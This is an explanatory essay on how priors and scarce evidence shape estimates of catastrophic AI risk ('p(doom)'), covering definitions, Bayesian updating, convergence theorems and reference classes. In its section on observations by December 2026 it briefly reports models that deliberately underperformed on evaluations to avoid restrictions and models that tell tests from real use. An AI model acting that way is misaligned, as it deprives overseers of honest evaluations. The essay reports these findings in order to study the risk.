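# Priors and Scarce Evidence in Estimates of Catastrophic AI Risk

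## What is being estimated, and how does evidence change an estimate?

Many AI researchers, company heads and forecasters have published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence wipes out humanity or ruins its future for good. This chance is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom", and published values run from practically zero to near certainty. No AI system has caused such an event, so nobody can estimate p(doom) by counting past cases. People instead rely on a starting belief, theoretical arguments and evidence about AI systems weaker than the ones that worry them. How much each should count is hard to decide, partly because two people who give a p(doom) are often estimating different things.

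### What counts as doom

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition of existential catastrophe goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2013 included both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life. In 2020, Toby Ord defined it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

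Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, quotes both and explains why extinction alone is too narrow a definition. A world dictatorship that AI makes impossible to overthrow, or a nuclear war that reduced the survivors to subsistence farming forever, would leave most people alive but could destroy about as much value as extinction. Not every end of the human species would be an existential catastrophe either, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, and successors who were intelligent, sentient and living well might keep most of what matters.

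The definition is awkward to apply because it requires a permanent loss. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of ever falling. If a catastrophe has happened only when the future actually loses most of its value, nobody living under the dictatorship could be sure that one had happened. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Under this definition, an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value counts as a catastrophe immediately, even if a small chance of escape remains. Greaves would accept either 90% or 50% as a large fraction.

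The word "catastrophic" on its own usually means something milder. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve it for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Their historical example is the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population.

These distinctions change the numbers a good deal. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of respondents said it would not be doom if AI systems permanently took control of the world but left people alive and comfortable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Only 21 people answered, so the percentage is weak evidence of opinion beyond that forum. But such permanent disempowerment falls under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, as a commenter points out in *Low P(x-risk) as the bailey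 for low P(doom)*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Two people who expect the same future could therefore report very different values of p(doom).

One person can also give different estimates for different outcomes. Grey and Segerie list 46% for Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. That figure is his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI, including through wars and other upheavals that he would not blame on AI directly. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. A reader who saw only the 46% could easily mistake it for the chance that AI kills everyone, though it is about four times his estimate for a takeover that kills most people.

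### By when, and on what condition

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that the term does more harm than good, largely because of this ambiguity. King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI kills humanity at any time in the indefinite future. Other people mean the next ten years. Commenters under King's essay suggest splitting the number in two, which shows why the date matters so much:

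P(doom by a date) ≈ P(AGI by that date) × P(doom by that date, given AGI)

The split leaves out any catastrophe that weaker AI might cause. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2100, and a 30% chance of leading to catastrophe soon after it arrives. The same view then gives a p(doom) of 3% for 2030 and 24% for 2100. A critic who thinks today's methods will never produce AGI, but that AGI would be very hard to control, could have an even wider gap between the two estimates.

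Some public estimates are more careful. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at greater than 10%. This estimate specifies an outcome and a date, but it gives only a lower bound on the probability and leaves open what Hubinger assumed about safety research and regulation over those ten years.

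People most often leave out the condition. One of King's commenters complains that p(doom) sounds like a constant of nature, when it depends on what people do about the danger. Christiano, for example, gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, but about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, another LessWrong discussion, participants consider asking for the chance of doom if somebody builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. One of them objects that developers will use whatever techniques exist by then, so the answer could drastically overstate the real risk, and listeners would mistake it for a forecast. The objection is fair, but the conditional question is still worth asking because its answer estimates how dangerous present methods are. A forecast also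 has to include a guess about how methods will change.

A usable estimate specifies an outcome, a date and a condition, as in "a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects by 2100, if development and safety work continue roughly as they are now". If any of the three is missing, it is unclear which evidence should raise or lower the number.

### What people have observed by December 2026

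AI has already done harm. Grey and Segerie cite the AI Incident Database, which documents over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, such as crashes of self-driving cars, biased hiring decisions and leaks of personal data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. It also says that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

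AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are also real and in wide use. When the report came out in February 2026, agents could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour. Now, in December 2026, they can do far more.

According to a summary of the report, Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), AI systems at the start of the year lacked the capabilities they would need to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. The same summary describes tests in which some models deliberately did badly on an evaluation after learning that a high score might lead to restrictions on them. The assessment dates from February and may not describe the stronger systems of December. Still, as of December 2026 nobody has publicly shown that any single AI system is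 both able to cause an existential catastrophe and disposed to do so.

Failing to show that a risk exists is weaker evidence of safety than showing that it does not exist. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench rules that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

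### How evidence changes an estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard tool for combining a starting belief with new evidence. It needs a definite claim, such as "AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 if development continues roughly as it is now", or "the danger is real" for short. The prior is the probability a person gives this claim before counting a particular piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability after counting it. The likelihood ratio, which connects the two, is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

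Suppose researchers test an AI model and get an alarming result. If that result would occur 60% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 3. A result that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate, even if it looks alarming.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 25% becomes 25 to 75, or 1 to 3. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

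posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The probability of a claim given the evidence equals the claim's prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The same formula holds for the claim's denial. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels the overall probability of the evidence and gives the rule above.

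In a hypothetical case, a sceptic starts at 0.1% and a pessimist at 25%. They see the same test result and agree that it is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

| | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.1% | 25% |
| Prior odds | 1 to 999 | 1 to 3 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 3 |
| Posterior odds | 1 to 333 | 1 to 1 |
| Posterior probability | about 0.3% | 50% |

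The pessimist's estimate has risen by 25 percentage points and the sceptic's by a fifth of a point. Both have tripled their odds, as the rule requires, so the small change does not mean that the sceptic ignored the evidence. To reach 50% from the original estimate, the sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999, meaning a result 999 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. A single experiment is unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

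After the test, the pessimist's odds are still 333 times the sceptic's, because evidence multiplies both sets of odds by the same number as long as the two people agree on what it means. If they disagree, the gap can grow. For example, if the sceptic decides that the result was a quirk of the test and gives it a likelihood ratio of 1, while the pessimist keeps to 3, the pessimist's odds become 999 times the sceptic's.

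The rule also shows how reassuring it is that no AI catastrophe has happened yet. Suppose the pessimist thinks that if AI is going to cause a catastrophe by 2100, there was a 2% chance that it would happen before December 2026. The absence of a catastrophe so far then has a probability of 98% if one will happen by 2100 and 100% if none will. The likelihood ratio is 0.98, which lowers the pessimist's estimate from 25% to about 24.6%. The same absence would be much stronger evidence against the view of somebody who had expected a catastrophe by 2025.

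### Known probabilities and deep uncertainty

In some fields the inputs to Bayes' rule come from data or from the structure of the problem. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people can work out the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A casino knows the chances at roulette from how the wheel is built. A life insurer learns the chances of death from large numbers of similar people. A businessman deciding whether to launch a new product has no such group of cases to count, and Knight thought this situation mattered most in business.

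Later researchers, many of them working on climate and infrastructure planning, developed methods for making decisions under "deep uncertainty", in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes. All three are unknown or disputed in the case of AI catastrophe.

Plenty of data does not always help, as titotal shows with the example of terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over fifty years, and the death tolls follow a clear statistical curve. Extending the curve to the death of everyone on Earth gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next fifty years, but titotal advises against taking this result seriously. The curve fits the data over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extends it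 over a further ten-millionfold range, where a very slight bend would make the answer a thousand times smaller. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism. A similar curve for AI deaths would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's AI, whereas the worry is about AI in later decades.

Without data to constrain them, estimates of AI risk can change for reasons unrelated to AI. titotal cites a 2023 survey of 912 college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute. When asked for a percentage, respondents gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause extinction before 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to complete the phrase "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two medians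 must be far off.

There is also no good way to check anyone's p(doom) afterwards. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this with ordinary forecasting, where a superforecaster (a person with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) may assign a 17% probability to each of hundreds of events. If about 17% of them happen, there is some reason to trust the number. No such set of comparable predictions exists for AI catastrophe.

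Bayes' rule still applies under deep uncertainty, because it holds for personal degrees of belief as well as for roulette. Anyone who starts at 25% and accepts a likelihood ratio of 3 must end at 50% to be consistent. But both numbers are inputs to the rule. A roulette wheel would fix them for everybody, whereas people have to judge them for themselves when estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. A sceptic and a pessimist can therefore agree on all the arithmetic and remain just as far apart on the starting probability.

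## When does evidence fail to overcome a prior?

A sceptic who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a pessimist who puts it at 25% could eventually agree. In much of science, people who start with very different beliefs end up agreeing once they have seen enough data, and several theorems explain why. But these theorems hold only under certain conditions, and the evidence about AI catastrophe does not yet meet the most important ones.

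### How shared evidence brings people together

The easiest case is a bent coin. *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture from QuantEcon, simulates two observers watching the same tosses. One starts out giving heads an 11% chance and the other 89%, while the true chance is 65%. After 600 tosses, about 64% of them heads, their estimates of the chance that the next toss is heads are 64% and 65%.

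Joseph Doob proved a general result of this kind in 1949, and Miller (2018) gives a full proof in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*. If every hypothesis implies a different pattern of data, and the true hypothesis is drawn at random from a person's prior, then with probability 1 the person's posterior concentrates around the truth as the data accumulate.

The guarantee in Doob's theorem can fail on any set of hypotheses with prior probability zero. Somebody who is certain that a coin is fair will never learn that it is bent, however many heads come up, because their prior gives zero probability to everything except a fair coin. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) warns that this exception is "less harmless than it might initially seem". Miller argues that a well-chosen prior makes the exception very small, at least when each hypothesis can be described by a few numbers.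 When a description needs infinitely many numbers, the exception can be very large even for a prior that looks sensible.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people see the same growing stream of evidence, and neither has ruled out anything the other considers possible, each should be certain that their opinions will converge in the long run. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related result in 1982 for hypotheses written in a formal language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* entry notes an obvious worry about both theorems, that the long run might be too long.

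If the true hypothesis has a low prior, evidence takes longer to establish it but can still do so. The time needed also depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* entry gives a convergence result with an explicit rate. If one hypothesis is true and a rival predicts different results, the chance that *n* experiments will push the rival's likelihood ratio below any chosen level is at least 1 − ψ/*n*, where ψ is smaller when the two hypotheses' predictions differ more.

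Seven independent test results, each three times as likely if the danger from AI is real as if it is not, would raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to about 69% and the pessimist's from 25% to 99.9%. If each result were only 1.02 times as likely, the sceptic would need about 350 of them to reach 50%.

### Which conditions fail for AI catastrophe

The biggest problem is that much of the available data fits both hypotheses. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes someone who tries to learn from endless tosses both a coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but never the denomination, because a nickel and a dime with the same bias land heads equally often. Good behaviour by a present-day chatbot may be similar. People would expect it if training reliably gave AI systems good aims, but also if training gave them bad aims that did no harm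 until the systems were powerful enough to act on them. Everyday good behaviour therefore does little to separate these two cases, and how far tests can separate them depends on the tests.

Evidence also cannot overcome a prior of exactly zero. Someone who gives AI catastrophe zero probability, perhaps because they think a machine cannot have aims, will stay at zero whatever happens. The sceptic at 0.1% has not made this mistake. But Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, point out that the Blackwell–Dubins condition requires a lot of agreement in advance, because it fails if one person gives any event a probability of zero and the other gives it one in a million.

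*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* goes further and proves that two priors drawn at random, under a very loose definition of "random", have zero probability of ever merging in even a weak sense. Real people's priors are not random, because people share most of their beliefs about physics and history. The result is therefore more a reason not to assume agreement than a prediction of permanent dispute. A catastrophe that happens in a way nobody has thought of is a more practical problem, because nobody's prior includes it.

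Blackwell and Dubins also assumed that the evidence eventually settles every question of interest. For the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, such evidence arrives when the catastrophe happens or when 2100 has passed. Governments and AI companies must make their decisions well before then.

### What a clean record is worth

So far AI has a clean record, in the sense that it has caused no existential catastrophe. Statisticians have a standard way to learn from such records. They treat each trial as having the same unknown chance of failure and often describe their starting belief with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, which works as if they had already seen *a* failures and *b* successes. After *n* real trials with *k* failures, the chance that the next trial fails is

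(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The Beta(1,1) prior treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The formula then becomes (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The table compares this prior with two others.

| Prior | Before any trial | After 10 clean trials | After 1,000 clean trials | After 11 trials, one a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 15% |
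| Beta(0.5,0.5) | 50% | 4.5% | 0.05% | 12.5% |
| Beta(0.01,1) | 1% | 0.09% | 0.001% | 8.4% |

After 10 clean trials, the highest estimate is about 90 times the lowest. Another 990 clean trials bring every estimate close to zero, but the highest is still about 100 times the lowest. With no failures, the numerator is just *a*, which comes entirely from the prior. A single failure brings all three estimates within a factor of two of one another. Engineers can learn from failures when they test light bulbs or unmanned rockets, but an existential catastrophe would do too much harm for anyone to learn about the risk that way.

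Statisticians can also do without a prior and ask which failure rates would make the record surprising. If the failure rate were 26%, ten clean trials in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so 26% is the 95% upper bound. This means only that ten clean trials cannot rule out rates below 26%, not that the next trial has a 26% chance of failing. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

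All these figures depend on the assumption that the chance of failure stays the same from one trial to the next, as Belot notes of the coin and roulette cases. That assumption is doubtful for AI because developers keep building stronger systems. A system too weak to cause a catastrophe will have a clean record whatever its aims are, so its record gives little information about a system strong enough to cause one. It is also unclear what to count as a trial. Counting AI models, years or chatbot conversations would each give a different *n*, and choosing between them means choosing a reference class.

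### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Researchers also disagree about clean records when the failure in question is extinction. People can never observe that humanity has died out. Several authors argue that this biases the historical record, just as interviewing only the survivors of a dangerous journey would bias an account of its dangers. They call the unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow". Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow creates no such bias.

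Suppose the risk of extinction is either 10% or 1% per century, and humanity has survived ten centuries. The probability of surviving that long is about 35% under the higher risk and 90% under the lower one, so a straightforward use of Bayes' rule favours the lower risk by a factor of 2.6. Proponents of the anthropic shadow argument object that anyone who checks the record will find that humanity has survived, whichever risk is correct, so the factor should be closer to 1.

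The usual reply is that being alive to check is itself evidence. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner from close range and all miss, the prisoner can reasonably conclude that they meant to miss, even though a dead prisoner could not have concluded anything. This seems right for the prisoner, but whether it also holds for the survival of a whole species depends on disputed theories of how people should reason from their own existence.

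The dispute makes almost no difference for AI so far. Even on the straightforward view, the absence of a catastrophe lowers the pessimist's 25% estimate by less than half a percentage point. The dispute does not arise for catastrophes that leave people alive, such as a permanent dictatorship, because survivors could observe them.

### Asteroids and "non-canonical" probabilities

Astronomers can estimate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth and kill everyone, although no asteroid has ever done so. They agree on the laws of motion, and every telescope observation narrows the range of paths the asteroid could be on. Two astronomers with different first guesses will reach nearly the same estimate long before any impact.

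*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on LessWrong in February 2026, calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific framework gives about the same value for it, given the available evidence. Asteroid risk meets this standard, but the essay argues that AI risk does not, even for an ideal Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power.

If one theory predicts that AI development ends in disaster, another predicts that it ends well, and both predict everything that has happened so far, then the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. Another year without disaster doesn't change anyone's mind about which is right. The essay illustrates this with an exchange between Bostrom, who compared building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, who compared it to an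 incoming asteroid. The essay uses the two men to represent frameworks and does not claim to describe their full views.

The same observation can also raise the estimated risk under one framework and lower it under another. Suppose a new AI model finds many zero-day exploits, which are ways to attack software through flaws that its makers do not yet know about. The risk goes up under the asteroid framework, where the discovery means that AI capabilities are growing faster than human control, but goes down under the surgery framework, where it is a warning that will alert regulators while there is still time.

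Two people who both follow Bayes' rule exactly can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of two polling experts and an election between two parties, each with two candidates in its primary. Both experts learn who won the primaries. One thinks the first party nominated its weaker candidate, and lowers that party's chance of winning from 42% to 33%. The other thinks the same candidate is the strongest of all four, and raises the party's chance from 58% to 67%.

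The essay then models the disagreement as a random walk, in which each new piece of evidence widens or narrows the gap. In this model, the two sides may never agree if more than half of the evidence widens the gap. The essay does not measure what fraction of real evidence about AI does so, so its prediction of lasting disagreement is a conjecture.

One formal way to favour simpler theories is to measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, and to halve the prior for every extra bit. This does not settle the priors, because the length depends on the programming language. Suppose the high-risk theories are 10 bits shorter than the low-risk ones in one language and 10 bits longer in another. The prior odds are then about 1,000 to 1 in favour of high risk in the first language and 1,000 to 1 against in the second. If the high-risk theories imply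 a 90% chance of doom and the low-risk ones 2%, the overall estimate is about 90% in the first language and 2% in the second.

The difference is bounded because a program of fixed length can translate one language into the other. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,000 would also cancel a 10-bit disadvantage. The choice of language therefore matters as much as the essay claims only if there is no evidence that discriminates between the hypotheses, so this part of the argument depends on the claim about likelihood ratios.

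The essay also formalises the difficulty of recognising a permanent loss. Any program that sorts simulated futures into doom and not doom has to stop at some point, and it will get some of them wrong because later events could always change the answer. The problem hardly affects an estimate of human extinction by 2100, because that outcome is in principle checkable.

### Does everyday knowledge already discriminate?

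One critic of the essay responded by imagining a planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants see a moon-sized meteor heading straight for them, and they can use physics and geology to work out what will happen, even though they have no past impacts to count. The critic argued that AI is similar because people who disagree about doom really disagree about algorithms, economics and politics. There is plenty of evidence about all three, the critic said, and an ideal reasoner could use it to overcome every relevant prior.

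The essay's author replied that the planet's inhabitants agree about how meteors work, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism. More data cannot settle a disagreement between two theories if both predict the data equally well. More computing power does not help either, because it lets a reasoner calculate the consequences of a prior exactly but cannot supply missing observations.

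The author is right that the quantity of evidence is not enough. But the reply depends on the rival theories predicting the same present, which is the point in dispute. Anyone can construct two theories that agree about the whole past and differ about the future. An astronomer could do so for asteroids by supposing that gravity will weaken next year. Astronomers ignore this theory because it is contrived, so even the asteroid estimate rests partly on a prior, though one that nearly everyone shares.

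Many of the theories that people actually hold about AI make different predictions about what will happen before any catastrophe. For example, they differ on whether training tends to produce hidden aims and whether governments respond to warnings, and people can look for evidence on both within a few years. The critic is therefore right that ordinary knowledge bears on AI risk, but today's knowledge may not be enough to bring everyone to the same estimate.

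The essay's claim that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors untouched is also too strong. It is true only of a pessimist who never commits to a date. A pessimist who expected a 10% chance of catastrophe in each year after superintelligence arrived would have given 50 years without a catastrophe a probability of only about 0.5%, and would have to reconsider if they occurred.

The essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should move their estimates. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. If the camps also expect such an event at different rates, every year with or without one is evidence that both accept. The zero-day example could become a fair test in the same way if both sides agreed, before the exploits appear,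 that new regulation within a year would count in favour of the surgery framework and that inaction would count against it.

### Why the extremes can stay with the prior

Even when people agree on a model and have good data, their estimates of the most extreme outcomes may depend on their priors. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have only limited data for estimating how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Weitzman found that the resulting uncertainty fattens the tails of the forecast, so extreme outcomes get more probability than they would if scientists knew the true values. Updating on data by Bayes' rule does not remove this effect.

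Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with a known centre, and a forecaster estimates its spread (standard deviation) from ten measurements. The table gives the chance, under two priors, that the next measurement lands far above the centre. The vague prior is a standard choice that contains almost no information about the spread. The firmer prior has the weight of ten extra measurements with the same spread as the real ones.

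| What the forecaster knows about the spread | Chance of landing more than 1 spread above the centre | Chance of landing more than 5 spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 15.9% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Ten measurements and a firmer prior | 16.5% | 1 in 29,000 |
| Ten measurements and a vague prior | 17.0% | 1 in 3,700 |

The three forecasters almost agree about ordinary outcomes. The two who have to estimate the spread differ by a factor of about eight on extreme outcomes, entirely because of their priors. Ten ordinary measurements give very little information about whether the true spread is much larger than it looks. More data would shrink the difference, but with any finite number of measurements, their forecasts' tails stay fatter than the bell curve's.

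Weitzman concluded from this that if the tail is fat enough and the possible losses have no ceiling, the expected loss can be infinite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. This result is known as the dismal theorem. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty do not meet. An infinite expected loss requires both a fat tail and what Nordhaus calls "unlimited exposure", so a ceiling on losses would prevent it.

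Nordhaus objects to the infinite expected loss, but his objection doesn't rule out the fatter tails. They are a further reason to distrust a tiny probability of AI catastrophe that comes from extending a curve of past harms, like the one for terrorist attacks. But they don't support a high estimate, since a fat tail can still contain very little probability.

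## Where can a prior for AI catastrophe come from?

The evidence so far has barely narrowed the gap between a sceptic at 0.1% and a pessimist at 25%, so it matters whether either can defend their starting number. Forecasters usually start with a reference class, the set of past cases they use to estimate how often something happens, and then adjust for what is special about the case at hand. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo recommended this "outside view" in 1993 because it tends to produce more realistic estimates than reasoning from the details alone.

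Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected many possible reference classes for superhuman AI. Depending on how one interprets and combines them, the prior for AGI causing human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The priors for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control are much higher, from 5% to 60%. Some critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, deny that any suitable reference class exists. People who agree with them can still set a prior by spreading their belief evenly over the possibilities, or by presuming that extraordinary claims are false until somebody provides strong evidence.

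### Past technologies

People have invented many powerful technologies, and none has wiped out humanity. If there have been 25 major ones, Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, gives the next one a 1 in 27 chance of causing extinction, or about 3.7%. If we count years instead, the rule gives about a 20% chance of extinction by the end of 2100, because industrial civilisation has lasted about 300 years without extinction and 74 years remain.

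The 20% comes from applying the rule over and over. After *n* clean trials, the chance that the next one is clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance that the one after that is clean too is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Most of the terms cancel when multiplied together, which leaves a simple formula:

chance of at least one failure in the next *m* trials = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

*A toy model for technological existential risk* (Harling, 2020) applies this formula to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, in which inventing a technology is like drawing a ball blindly from an urn. White balls are fairly harmless, a black ball means extinction, and nobody has drawn a black one yet. The table adds Harling's four ways of counting draws to the two above.

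| What counts as a trial | Past trials | Future trials | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major technology | 25 | 1 | 3.7% |
| A year of industrial civilisation | 300 | 74 | 20% |
| A year since farming began (Harling) | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since most technology began to appear (Harling) | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 (Harling) | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
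| $1 billion of economic output since 1750 (Harling) | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

The estimates run from 1% to 90%, although humanity's record of survival is the same in every row. When there are many trials, the estimate depends on how many lie ahead compared with how many have already happened, and the size of the unit hardly matters. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the next century will produce almost ten times as much as people have produced since 1750, so most of the trials are still to come if they are counted by economic output.

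The gap between 3.7% and 20% also comes from the number of draws. The 3.7% is the chance that a single draw is a black ball. Twenty-five technologies in 300 years is one every 12 years, so about six more would arrive by 2100, and six more draws have a 19% chance of including a black ball. Anyone who wants to use the 3.7% for AI first has to decide whether AI is one technology or a long series of increasingly capable ones, and the historical record cannot settle that.

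It is also unclear which past inventions to include. Freitas-Groff searched a timeline of inventions for ones that an observer at the time might have feared would cause extinction. Sorting them into about ten broad categories gave a 4.5% chance of extinction within ten years of the next threatening invention, while counting about 90 inventions separately gave 0.5%.

Laplace's rule also tends to overestimate the chance of events that have never happened. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* traces this to the 50% chance that the rule gives before any trial. In 2003, when builders finished London's Gherkin skyscraper, the rule would have given it a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. The essay recommends choosing a more sensible first-year probability, using other reference classes or common sense. This is an improvement, but the estimate then depends on the probability chosen.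 If the chance of extinction in the first industrial year was 1 in 1,000, the estimate for the next 74 years falls from 20% to about 5%. If it was 1 in 10,000, the estimate falls to 0.7%.

A commenter on Harling's essay suggests that the urn may contain no black balls. Laplace's rule gives this possibility zero probability. Suppose somebody gives it a 50% chance instead, and otherwise accepts the rule. Three hundred years without a black ball are certain if the urn has none, but have only a 1 in 301 chance under Laplace's assumptions. The probability that the urn has any black balls therefore drops to 1 in 302, and the chance of extinction by 2100 to about 0.07%. Counting months instead of years would make that chance about twelve times smaller.

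The rule may also underestimate the risk. It assumes a constant chance of failure, which is as doubtful for technology in general as for AI systems, because the technologies that cause catastrophe may come later.

Past technologies provide some evidence that people survive alarming inventions, so anyone who assigns a high prior to AI catastrophe needs a reason to think AI is different. But this reference class cannot determine the prior even to within a factor of a thousand.

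### Past mass deaths

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt counts deadly events instead of inventions. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year. Events ten times as deadly were about a tenth as frequent. This gives a 0.2% chance per year of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, or about 5% over 25 years.

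Extending the pattern to an event that kills everyone would give 0.02% per year, or about 1.5% by 2100, from all causes together. Steinhardt does not take this step, and it would be unsafe for the same reason as titotal's extrapolation from terrorist attacks. The pattern already overpredicts smaller events, those that killed less than 1% of humanity. The rate itself is also uncertain because historians have recorded recent disasters more fully than older ones.

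An even bigger difficulty is that all 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics. A rate based on them applies to AI only if AI causes disasters about as often as the causes of past disasters did. Steinhardt therefore also looks at what those causes had in common. Some, such as climate changes, were large from the start. Others could grow, either because they copied themselves, like a pathogen, or because they involved people acting together, like an army. AI software can copy itself, and developers could probably train AI systems to coordinate in very large groups. Few other technologies have either property.

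Steinhardt also counts in AI's favour the fact that no new technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale. Overall, Steinhardt judges that AI adds 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within 25 years. Only the 5% comes from counting past events. People who accept the same historical record could disagree about most of the estimate, because the 10 points depend on how much weight the similarities deserve.

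### Species displaced by more capable ones

The most alarming reference class is the arrival of humans. Freitas-Groff cites estimates that about half of megafauna (very large animal) species died out soon after people reached them, along with 67% of genera, the broader groups that species belong to. If superhuman AI would affect humans as humans affected megafauna, a prior of 50% or more looks reasonable. Freitas-Groff gives this reference class more weight than any other, partly because people who worry about AI already use the comparison. Their arguments are often about intelligence in general, so the same arguments should also apply to intelligent animals.

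But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight lowers the 50% to 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out, but the fate of mice never depended on them. The choice among these priors depends on whether AI would be more like humans in particular or like intelligent animals in general.

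Knowing how extinctions happen can help in setting a prior. Steinhardt explains that most predators do not wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences and the predators starve when prey become rare. Humans escaped both limits by reaching places where the animals had never met them and by eating a varied diet, which let them hunt one species to extinction and live on others. Losses were lightest in Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside people.

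This mechanism partly supports the comparison with AI, because people have had no chance to evolve defences against it. But today's AI systems depend on people to make chips and run power stations, whereas Steinhardt finds that a species that drives another to extinction generally does not need it in order to spread. AI's dependence on people offers protection only while it lasts. People can also design AI and test it before release, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like. The high percentages are therefore a good reason to take the danger seriously, but they are not a measured rate for anything closely resembling AI.

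### Equal weights over possibilities

People who reject all these comparisons may turn to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to each possibility when nothing favours one over another. It works well for dice, because the faces are alike and everybody agrees there are six. But when there is more than one reasonable way to divide up the possibilities, the principle can give different probabilities for the same event.

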